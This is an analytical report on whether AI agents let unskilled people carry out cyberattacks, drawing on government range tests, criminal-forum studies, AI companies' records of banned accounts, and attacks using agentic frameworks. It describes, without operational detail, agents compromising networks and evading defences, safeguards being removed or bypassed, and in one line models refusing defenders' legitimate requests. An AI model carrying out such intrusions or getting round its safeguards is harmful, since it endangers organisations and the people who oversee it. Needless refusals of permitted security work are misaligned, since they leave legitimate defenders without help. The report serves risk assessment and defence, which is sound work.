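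It did suggest that human steering, a bigger budget or better supporting software could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with different prompting. Expertise may therefore still help with models that fall just short of a task, although the best models no longer needed it on this range. If so, both novices and experts could attack more, and experts might stay ahead on the hardest targets.

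The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which told organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's warning against treating the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's basic security standards. That seems fair. If an agent can take over a network that specialists had tried to secure, it would be surprising if badly maintained ones could resist it, even allowing for the head start.

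### Networks that nobody is watching

The largest gap in all these tests is that no security team tried to stop the agents. Antivirus software follows its rules and leaves the intruder free to try something else, whereas a security team can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password and look for what else the intruder has touched.

A few studies partly fill the gap. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, is an open test suite with eight company-like ranges containing 156 internal machines. Its researchers tested six AI systems and saw them alter their attack code to get past defences on the machines. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI attackers against AI defenders in live contests, partly because earlier benchmarks hardly measured defence at all. The defenders also had to keep their services available, as a real company must. Neither study isolates how much an agent's success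 falls when a human security team responds. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same agent against the same network with and without the team.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the fall could be large. Suppose defenders have a fixed chance $q$ of noticing and ejecting the intruder in each hour of an attack. The chance that an attack lasting $T$ hours finishes first is

$$(1-q)^T$$

The run times from Zero Energy show how much this depends on speed. The detection rates are invented.

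| Attack | Duration | Finishes first if $q$ is 2% | Finishes first if $q$ is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | 5.3 hours | 90% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | 15.4 hours | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median run | 42.6 hours | 42% | 1% |

On a test network with no defenders, the two models look equally successful. If each hour carried a 10% chance of detection, a typical run of the newer, faster model would be nearly 20 times as likely to finish as one of the slower model. Tests without defenders therefore miss much of the value of speed, and they may overstate what the slower model could do against a company with a good security team.

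A constant hourly rate is a crude assumption because some actions are much more conspicuous than others. Agents that experiment a lot probably set off many alerts. AISI's ranges have carried no penalty for setting off an alert, so the agents tested there had no reason to be careful. An agent instructed to stay quiet might avoid detection for longer, or it might become so slow that it gained nothing. The NCSC expects attacks of this kind to be detectable for now.

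Detection protects an organisation only if somebody is available to respond. A small firm whose only administrator works office hours could lose control of its network overnight to a run of median length. Such firms are also plausible victims for a novice who doesn't mind which organisation they attack.

Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and AISI plans to add them. The results of such tests will be harder to interpret than scores on a passive network because they will depend on how good the defenders are. Specialists who expect an attack that week may do far better than a company's night shift. The defenders may also have their own AI, an effect that none of the attack-only tests measure.

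### Which models a novice can get

AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so a member of the public couldn't simply have repeated it. For the public release of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI tightened the safeguards on higher-risk security work and added vetting for people who want broader access. It had taken a similar approach in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that only vetted defenders received it. The restrictions also hinder defenders, many of whom had been complaining that models refused their legitimate requests.

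Safeguards on these hosted models, which people use through the developer's own service, have become stronger. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get round them, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and monitors those accounts more closely. A novice who asks for an attack on a named company without trying to get round the safeguards will probably be refused more often than the requests in the test were.

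RAND's retest shows the limits of this protection, at least in spring 2026. Sperisen and colleagues solved every challenge with publicly available models, despite whatever safeguards those models had. But the challenges were practice targets, and a model that helps with a practice target may still refuse to attack a real company.

Refusals are almost no obstacle to an attacker who uses an open-weight model. The developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people who have the weights can often remove its training to refuse. AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in summer 2026, and their safeguards hardly hindered the testing.

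GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, performed about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as Opus 4.6, one of the two models RAND used. A downloadable model could therefore plausibly have solved RAND's challenges within about four months of Opus 4.6's release, although RAND didn't test one. On the corporate range, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. This suggests that open models may lag most on long attacks, but AISI considers its range results weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

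Open models are also cheaper. A 100-million-token run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.6, an attacker could have made about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra runs are of limited use, though, because DeepSeek's model did worse on the corporate range than Sonnet 4.5 had. If a model lacks the ability to get past a particular step, most of the 70 runs will stop there.

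AISI put open models' overall lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Mythos Preview first completed the corporate range in April 2026, so at that lag an open model would do the same between August and November. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so an open model would match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

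These dates assume that open models will keep pace with the unusually large jumps of 2026, and AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict this. The most capable open models also need far more hardware than most people have at home, so a novice would probably use one through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers much as OpenAI does. Criminals with some money and technical knowledge could run a private copy, and might then sell access to people with neither.

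## What criminal forums show about unskilled users

If novices were already getting useful help from attack software, some of them would probably mention it on the forums and chat channels where offenders trade tools and ask for advice. Researchers can read these discussions to see what people try, recommend and give up on when nobody has set them a task. A trial can show that a chatbot helps a novice on a practice network, but not whether that novice would have used it when they could easily download a ready-made script instead.

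### The CrimeBB study

Researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde conducted the largest study of this kind. One of them, Ben Collier, had earlier joined Clayton in arguing that technical skill rarely decides who succeeds in cybercrime. The team used CrimeBB, a database of more than 100 million posts from underground and dark web forums, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. The study first appeared in March 2026, and the researchers later extended it to July.

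For the main analysis, the researchers searched for words such as "AI", "prompt" and "Claude" and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They chose 3,203 threads to read closely. They picked 300 at random and 300 from across the topics a statistical model found, and a language model chose the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

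The mixture of samples mattered because the language model tended to select long, detailed threads about coding, which gave a misleading picture on their own. The other samples included more common uses of AI that the model had missed. The researchers also used the model to flag threads in which someone said AI had helped them past an obstacle. It flagged 106, which would have been the closest figure to a count of uplift, but its finer labels were almost always wrong and the researchers discarded them. Their conclusions about skill therefore rest on their reading of the threads rather than on a measured success rate.

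### What beginners got from AI

Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards and suited to crime. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future of hacking, but hardly anyone described learning a skill or producing a working tool. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results elsewhere.

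Most of the people who reported benefits could already program. They used AI for ordinary programming tasks, such as finding errors, which they had previously done with a search engine. Several members explained that users had to be able to tell which part of the code had failed before they could ask the AI for the right fix. Beginners could more easily use ready-made scripts, which their makers sell, or give away once the scripts have become less effective.

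AI spread furthest in businesses that were already heavily automated. Members used it to fill websites that earn advertising money, run social media bots, and keep up conversations in romance scams. It also helped them disguise automated activity as human. These schemes typically earn only a few hundred dollars a week, and very few involve breaking into a network.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) reached a similar conclusion from different data in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, which analysed 163 conversations on 21 forums from January to July 2025. They judged that criminals were still experimenting with AI, and that it seemed more promising for scams than for malware. The conversations mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. Forum members were divided. One thought AI had lowered the barrier "a little bit" for scripts and phishing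 emails but not for good malware, while another found it frightening to imagine what a beginner who could barely code might do with it.

### Two possible futures

Before turning to the data, the CrimeBB researchers described two ways AI might change cybercrime. In the first, one person runs a complete criminal business with a package of AI agents, which do the work that criminals now buy from each other. In the second, chatbots help more beginners enter the market and let each programmer maintain more projects, but the market's structure stays the same. The market also fills with fragile products whose owners don't understand the code.

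Neither future had arrived by the end of 2025. The first depends on agents that can work largely unsupervised, but the researchers found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal operations. Nobody on these forums was selling AI services to set up servers, manage networks of hijacked computers or launder money. The second depends on AI making beginners noticeably more capable, but most beginners were still better off with scripts. Criminals had instead added AI to their existing work, much as legitimate software companies had.

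The second future is close to the claim about unskilled attackers, so the study is evidence against that claim for this period, but more so for chatbots and coding assistants than for attack planners. The forum members were mostly trying to write and maintain software, whereas a planner's user wants to complete an intrusion and may not care whether anybody could maintain the code afterwards. Hardly any members were discussing agents that carry out attacks, so their disappointment with chatbots is weak evidence of how a novice would do with such an agent.

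### What an unskilled offender could already buy

Criminals have been selling services to people without technical skills for many years. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues) describes a traditional market in which a very small group writes attack tools, a slightly larger one packages and sells them, and a crowd of script kiddies uses them. Buyers still have to find an honest seller among the scammers and get the tool working, and they often pay a high price.

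Renting removes the last of these difficulties. The seller runs the equipment and the customer pays to use it, an arrangement known as cybercrime-as-a-service. A "booter", for example, charges a fee to flood a website with traffic until the site goes offline. Other suppliers rent out botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, or provide hosting and tolerate criminal customers. Collier and colleagues say that people who rent such services need no technical skill at all. An attack planner can hardly reduce the skill these crimes require any further.

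However, a booter doesn't get anyone into a company's network, and the supply of other services has been patchier. Van Wegberg's *Plug and Prey?* measured sales on anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, and found that outsourcing options were limited and sales often modest. It conservatively estimated total revenue from cybercrime products at $15 million or more, about $2 million a year. Criminals also trade elsewhere, and the market has had almost a decade to grow. Still, the figures suggest that a novice couldn't simply buy every part of an intrusion. A planner would help most with the parts that nobody sells and add almost nothing where a cheap service already exists.

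### Getting paid, finding partners and keeping things running

The CrimeBB researchers argue that coding wasn't what held most offenders back. If so, software that takes over the technical work doesn't remove their main obstacles.

Turning a crime into money is the best documented of these obstacles. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied nine communities on Dread, a dark web forum modelled on Reddit, using posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026. They arranged the communities by their role in a fraud and counted mentions of AI in each.

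| Role in the fraud | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools and skills | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering the proceeds | 5 | 0.04% |

The laundering board had five mentions of AI. It would have had about 117 if its users had mentioned AI as often as those on the hacking board. Laundering posts also drew the most replies, nearly six each, which Sundriyal and colleagues attribute to the task's complexity. The counts for all boards are somewhat too low because the search looked for product names and terms like "LLM" and missed people who wrote only "AI". The counts also measure discussion rather than use, and launderers may have reasons to discuss their methods less than hackers do.

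A novice doesn't have to launder money personally. Specialists called initial-access brokers sell entry to networks, and a ransomware gang might buy access from a beginner. But the beginner then has to convince the gang that the access is real, and avoid being cheated. Activity on Dread is consistent with specialists depending on one another. About 72% of the 50,761 accounts took part in only one stage of the fraud, and only 89 were active in all three of the last stages and at least one earlier one. Some people presumably use several accounts, so the number of people active in that many stages could be higher.

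The social obstacle is harder to assess. The CrimeBB researchers found that newcomers valued a hacking community's company and identity as much as its knowledge, and that many disliked the idea of learning from a machine. That would limit how many new offenders a planner or chatbot could create. But the evidence comes entirely from people who had joined a forum. Someone happy to get everything from an AI agent has much less reason to join a forum, and so wouldn't appear in the data.

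Upkeep looks like the weakest of the three obstacles. Collier and colleagues show that criminal services depend on dull administrative work, and that suppliers burn out and withdraw their services. A planner such as Bounty Hunter does none of this work, but AI agents might. In the first half of 2026, forum members who discussed agents were mostly using them for routine maintenance and bots. Upkeep also limits a novice with a single target much less than someone who wants to run a lasting business, because the novice has little to maintain.

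### Why silence is hard to interpret

People who fail are more likely to ask for help than people who succeed. Suppose that 1,000 beginners try an AI tool, that a tenth of those who fail complain on a forum, and that one in fifty of those who succeed mention it there. A 5% success rate would produce 95 complaints and one success story, while a 30% rate would produce 70 complaints and six success stories. Someone reading the forum would still conclude that the tool doesn't work, even though six times as many beginners had succeeded with it.

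The CrimeBB researchers are aware of this problem. They argue that real gains would have produced a trade in tools, guides and services, since members earn status by showing off and money by selling. This is reasonable and fits how earlier criminal techniques spread, but their own data include a case that weakens it. When members asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, which could already do much of the job. No market developed because the legitimate product was good enough. A novice who could run an intrusion with an ordinary AI subscription wouldn't need a criminal supplier either.

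A decline in discussion is just as ambiguous. Threads about mass-producing articles with AI declined after an early peak, and the researchers took this as a sign that the technique had matured. Talk about dark AI also declined, but they read that as a loss of interest in something that had never worked. Both readings are plausible given the content of the threads, but counting threads couldn't have distinguished a mature technique from an abandoned one.

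CrimeBB also covers only forums that anyone can join. Dupont and colleagues drew about 45% of their conversations from XSS and Exploit, two forums that admit members by invitation or after vetting. They still found mostly experiments, so the absence of such forums from CrimeBB probably doesn't explain its result for early 2025. Even on XSS and Exploit, members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and some posters are security analysts pretending to be criminals. Neither study includes what small groups say in private.

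Forums show especially little about what happens to newcomers. On Dread, accounts active in fewer than three stages made a median of two posts or comments and disappeared in less than a day. Their users might have given up, found what they needed or come back under another name.

### Changes during 2026

The update to the CrimeBB study found that coding with AI, especially with Claude, had become widespread on the forums from January 2026. The researchers still thought that only skilled members were using it effectively, and they noted many complaints from beginners. This part of their evidence is weaker because the language model selected 548 of the 575 threads they read, and they had warned that its selections were unrepresentative.

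The complaints also seem to conflict with results from the picoCTF competition, where first-time competitors suddenly began solving far more hard challenges in the same year. One likely reason for the difference is that competitors are told what to attack and when they have succeeded. An offender who wants a saleable product has to decide what to build, keep it working and find customers. In 2026, many forum members announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

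Security companies have reported much larger changes. Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity* (2026) reports a measurement by the company Flashpoint that criminal discussion of AI rose 1,500% between November and December 2025. That is a sixteenfold increase, but it could be from 10 discussions to 160 or from 10,000 to 160,000. The figure also measures only discussion, which a news story can increase without anyone becoming a better attacker. For comparison, none of the AI topics that the CrimeBB researchers tracked to December 2025 had more than 100 new threads in a month.

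*Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found members of criminal forums who feared losing work to AI. Their fear would make sense if customers could now do what they used to pay a specialist to do, but it would make equal sense if one specialist could now do the work of five.

By the summer, underground marketplaces were selling AI models without safeguards, as well as tools that make sophisticated attacks easier to launch, according to Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). The CrimeBB researchers had looked for such products and not found them. In the same article, Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, says hackers still prefer Claude and ChatGPT because running an open model takes considerable expertise and computing power.

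*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen keys to commercial AI services, so the keys' owners pay for the computing. Bitsight also measured a 67% rise in discussion of AI agents.

This is the kind of trade the CrimeBB researchers said they would expect if AI were making a real difference to hacking. It weakens their argument, which relied on the absence of such a market, at least for the period after their data end in July. It doesn't show that the tool works, since dark AI sold on its reputation for years, or that beginners are buying it. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes a criminal AI economy in which people still mainly share prompts, tools and access in order to expand existing kinds of fraud, which is close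 to what the CrimeBB researchers found. But the forum studies ended before attack frameworks spread more widely in late 2026, and they can't identify novices who use AI without posting about it. Some of those novices may be among the account holders that companies such as Anthropic have banned.

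## What records of banned AI accounts show

A company that hosts an AI model can see users' requests and the model's replies, even for people who never post on a forum. When the model works as an agent, the output of each command also returns to the model, so the company can sometimes see whether a step of an attack worked.

A user's requests can also show how much they know. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who showed knowledge of how Windows works internally. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who got remote programming jobs under false identities and apparently couldn't write basic code without Claude.

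The company can't see what users do elsewhere. They may copy code to another computer, ask another company's model for help, or already have a tool that does the same job.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to identify the attack techniques involved.

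They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques mentioned in the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 distinct techniques and all 14 tactics ATT&CK had at the time. Accounts averaged 16.7 observations, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques. Because these figures are so close, each technique seems to be counted once per account, however often the person used it. If so, someone who asked about a technique once counts the same as someone who used it on fifty victims.

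Most people wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to another inside a network). The study is therefore mostly about making tools, which ordinary planners such as Caldera don't do for their users.

About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so most of these people had an AI agent available, even if they mainly wanted it for programming. Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat window and those who used only agentic tools. This is a little surprising if agents help attackers more than chatbots do, but the comparison is weak because few accounts lacked an agent.

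### What the risk score measures

The researchers gave each account a score out of 100 by adding three components.

| Component | Maximum | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | The model's ability to enable the harm, and an interface that makes automation easy |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

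Traditional risk formulas multiply such components, so the result is zero if any component is zero. This is because an attack that lacks an essential component will fail. Guru and colleagues added the components instead, because they wanted to find all the accounts that deserved attention, including ones where a component was missing or unclear.

Suppose a user with obvious criminal intent has made working malware but has no known victims. With invented marks of 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, the sum is 60 and the product is zero. An investigator would rightly want to see that account. But the 60 measures how concerning the account is. Guru and colleagues say their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a score of 60 doesn't mean an account is twice as likely to break into something as one with 30.

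The score doesn't measure uplift either, although Guru and colleagues sometimes discuss it as if it did. Skill adds points, so a beginner scores lower than an expert who does the same things with the same model. Scores could rise simply because more capable people had started using Claude. To check this, the researchers removed skill from the score, and the accounts stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96). The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Skill therefore has little effect on the ranking, provided that they measured it well.

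The study's most quoted result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. A small rise in scores can increase this share a lot when many accounts are close to the cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would have to rise by only about six points to produce the whole change.

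The activity also changed little. The median stayed at 16 techniques, and the most common techniques were largely the same. Searching for accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that attackers were using AI later in their attacks. Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle".

Better detection could also have produced the rise. Suppose Claude has 2,000 low-risk malicious users and 1,000 higher-risk ones in each half of the year. If Anthropic catches 10% of both groups in the first half, a third of the accounts it bans are higher-risk. If it then learns to catch 25% of the higher-risk users and still catches 10% of the others, the higher-risk share rises to 56%, even though the users haven't changed.

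Anthropic was improving its detection during this period. In August 2025 it announced it was developing a new classifier (an automatic detector) after finding a criminal who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also report that more people were asking for help inside networks, which is more direct evidence of a real change, but the same detectors found those people.

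### Sixteen techniques and twenty

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do work inside a compromised network for less sophisticated people, work that used to require technical knowledge. Help Net Security put the same conclusion in its headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*.

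If AI supplied the skill that beginners lack, beginners and experts would use similar numbers of techniques. But the gap between them could also be small because Anthropic measured skill badly. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, using factors such as the expertise a task required and whether the tools were custom-made. It could therefore mistake an expert who writes hasty prompts for a beginner, or a beginner whose agent writes custom tools for an expert.

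Random grading errors shrink the gap between groups. Suppose that unskilled users really employ 14 techniques on average and skilled users 22. If a quarter of the people in each graded group belong in the other one, the averages become

$$0.75 \times 14 + 0.25 \times 22 = 16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.75 \times 22 + 0.25 \times 14 = 20$$

These figures match Anthropic's, although the true gap is twice as large. An error rate of a quarter doesn't seem absurd for judging strangers by their messages, though nobody knows the real one.

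A count of techniques also doesn't measure whether they worked. Someone who asks for malware that hides from antivirus software, collects files and sends them out can be counted as using several techniques before running anything. A beginner whose attempts keep failing might even try more techniques than an expert. Experts' accounts contain only the tasks they wanted help with, so their counts may leave out much of what they can do.

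The choice of accounts probably narrowed the gap further. A beginner who gave up after three messages would leave too little detail for the study, so the least skilled group may consist of unusually determined beginners.

A much better test would compare how often low-skill and high-skill users succeeded inside real networks. Guru and colleagues write that more low- and mid-skill people were using AI in live operations by the second half of the year, but they don't say how many. For lateral movement, the number can't exceed 54, the total number of accounts that used AI for it. Anthropic could probably calculate success rates for some accounts, because many used an agent that received the results of its own commands.

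Anthropic's conclusion may well be right, and the tests in which agents completed attacks from plain requests make it more plausible. The similar technique counts provide little support for it.

### An espionage group and a ransomware seller

Anthropic gave the study's highest score, the maximum of 100, to the group behind an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. The group, which Anthropic describes as state-sponsored, compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

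The group did this with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts had used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolding, the software the group had built around Claude Code. This software connected the model to existing security tools and let it run as an agent. Claude explored networks, exploited a flaw, stole login details, used them to get further into the networks, and adapted to systems nobody had anticipated. People set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

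The campaign shows that an AI agent can do most of a planner's work against real organisations, which none of the laboratory demonstrations could show. But the operators were capable. They knew which targets they wanted, built the system and kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them. The campaign is therefore evidence that automation lets a skilled group do more with less labour. It doesn't show what a novice could have done with an ordinary copy of Claude Code.

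A British ransomware seller is a better example of someone who lacked skill. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. According to Anthropic, the seller had been offering ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200. The seller appeared unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude, yet Anthropic judged the product to be capable after a technical analysis.

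If Anthropic read the seller's requests correctly, AI enabled someone who couldn't make ransomware to make it. This is close to the "novel-capability flag" that Vaccaro and colleagues proposed, and it contrasts with the forum researchers' finding that beginners hardly ever described making a working tool with AI.

But the buyers would still have needed a way into a victim's network, and some could presumably have bought ransomware from somebody else. Anthropic describes the seller's products and advertisements but reports no attacks that used the products. The case is therefore good evidence of uplift in writing malware but weak evidence of uplift in completing an intrusion. It is also a single case, which Anthropic selected because it was striking.

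The espionage group had both skill and confirmed victims, and the seller seems to have had neither. A case that fully supported the claim would involve an unskilled attacker with confirmed victims.

### Stronger claims in September 2026

Anthropic came closer to claiming this in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. One heading reads "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic also warns that these are its most notable cases and aren't typical of misuse.

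Several of the people involved were clearly not beginners. One case involved a Russian espionage operation with its own collection of malware. Another involved a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates. Both were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations.

The best candidate for an unskilled attacker made more capable by AI is a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone in spring 2026. This person targeted 42 organisations, mainly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist had a custom scanner, an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, and a search engine for looking up political opponents in stolen data. Someone who could plan all that could probably program already, but Claude helped develop the exploit and may have supplied much of the rest.

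Anthropic says that an operation's sophistication no longer shows investigators who is behind it. If that is true, it also undermines the skill grades in the 832-account study. Claude based those grades partly on how advanced each person's tools were, and tools reveal less about their user's skill when an AI contributed more to them.

The September cases contain some evidence that attackers can manage without understanding their targets. Anthropic investigated criminals who appeared to be affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. They often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and left the details to it. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic writes that such operators "may not directly understand each target environment".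 But they had stolen credentials, a supply of targets and a way of making money, so AI replaced only part of their expertise.

In this report, Anthropic defines uplift as the harm caused with AI beyond what would have been caused without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale mostly correspond to what Rodriguez and colleagues call throughput uplift, which can occur without any new attackers.

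### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic can only study the accounts it detects, and these could over-represent either experts or beginners. Skilled attackers may split a task into harmless-looking requests and go undetected. Beginners may ask so bluntly that Claude refuses, and then leave before there is enough detail to analyse. Without knowing how many of each group are missing, nobody can use the 832 accounts to estimate how many unskilled attackers there are.

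The study is poor evidence for one of its main findings, that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for their detail, so the size of their sample doesn't reflect the number of attackers.

An account also doesn't always represent one person. A criminal may use several, and the hacktivist spent a month using only stolen keys to other customers' AI services. Activity on a stolen key appears under the owner's name, which makes it harder to find and to connect with a particular attacker.

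Records from a single provider are also incomplete. People who expect a ban may prefer open-weight models, and others may use Claude for one stage of an attack and a rival model for the next. Anthropic's records overrepresent low-skill users if those users tend to stay with well-known chatbots, but miss them if they buy access to unrestricted models.

The records also lack a comparison group. The ideal group would be similar would-be attackers without AI, whom an AI company can't observe. Anthropic could compare people before and after they gained access to a better model, but their skill and goals might have changed in the meantime.

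Finally, Anthropic is reporting on its own product. Publishing embarrassing cases suggests some candour, but a company that sells AI may also benefit if people believe its models are powerful and its safeguards work. Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the analysis, so this was not an independent check. Outsiders would need anonymised account summaries, with the skill grades removed, to test whether human experts would grade the users the same way.

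### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers "novel offensive capabilities". It described attackers as adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, because a capability that has long existed can still be new to a particular person. Ransomware has existed for decades, but the British seller apparently couldn't have written it alone. Anthropic also agrees that the attacks are familiar, and reports that none of its September cases depended on an entirely new kind of technique. The companies differ more over whether AI is changing who can attack, which OpenAI's statement about novelty doesn't address.

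OpenAI's assessment also predates the big improvements in agents during 2026, and two OpenAI reports from that year don't update its view of network intrusions. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concern scams and influence operations, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) deals with propaganda.

Google has evidence from beyond its own users because it also investigates break-ins for customers. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers mostly use AI as everyone else does, for research and solving technical problems. Google thinks this lowers the barrier to entry for complex operations and frees attackers' staff to concentrate on strategy. Only organisations that already have staff get the second benefit, and most of Google's examples are state-linked groups or established criminals.

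A single provider's account records can miss AI-assisted attacks. Google found that well-known criminals were planning a mass attack through a previously unknown software flaw, and it was highly confident that an AI model had helped them find and exploit it. Google didn't think they had used its own model, Gemini, so Gemini's account records alone would probably not have revealed the plan.

Google's later reports put more emphasis on automation. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case in which attackers used agents to compromise a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in under six hours. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, covers the same September report. "Lesser-resourced" could describe unskilled attackers or a few experts with little money.

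By November, Google was describing a growing move from basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Anthropic says that frameworks anyone can download now reproduce much of what the espionage group had to build itself.

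## What intrusions using free attack frameworks show

By the autumn of 2026, anyone could download an agentic attack framework for free, and investigators were finding such frameworks in attacks on real organisations. These intrusions avoid one weakness of laboratory tests, because nobody had set up the networks to contain a way in. However, investigators often learn very little about the attacker, even when they learn a lot about the damage.

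### The NCSC's warning

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC warned organisations about these frameworks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving frameworks originally built for authorised testing. Attackers had become faster and more persistent, and could attack on a larger scale at lower cost. The NCSC attributed this largely to the spread of the frameworks, combined with cheap open models and the illegal resale of access to commercial ones.

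The rest of the assessment was less alarming. The NCSC wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

The same post credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", which seems to contradict this. But "tools" probably refers to the programs that the agents run, which Faisal (2026) describes in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* as common, off-the-shelf security software. Attackers already had those programs. The frameworks add agents that use them quickly and exhaustively, adjust after each failure and cost little to run.

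The NCSC's reassurance is about the "typical threat actor", so it applies mostly to established attackers. Someone who already breaks into companies for a living may gain no new kind of attack from a framework. A novice could have downloaded the same programs years ago, but wouldn't have known which one to run or what to do with the results, and so could still gain a great deal.

### The European Commission

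The NCSC named Artex, released in July 2026, as the framework getting the most attention. Its best-known victim is the European Commission, which noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026). The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services for more than ten days.

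The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools but didn't name any. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber security body, had identified the link to Artex. Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff in general and knew of no ransom demand. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that the Commission had restored most of the services when it confirmed the attack on 19 November, but that the full extent of the damage was still unclear.

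The Commission's defences worked in part, since its staff detected the attack and took several services offline as a precaution. Some of the ten days of disruption may therefore have come from the response. That disruption still did harm, so an attacker can cause trouble without getting far into a network.

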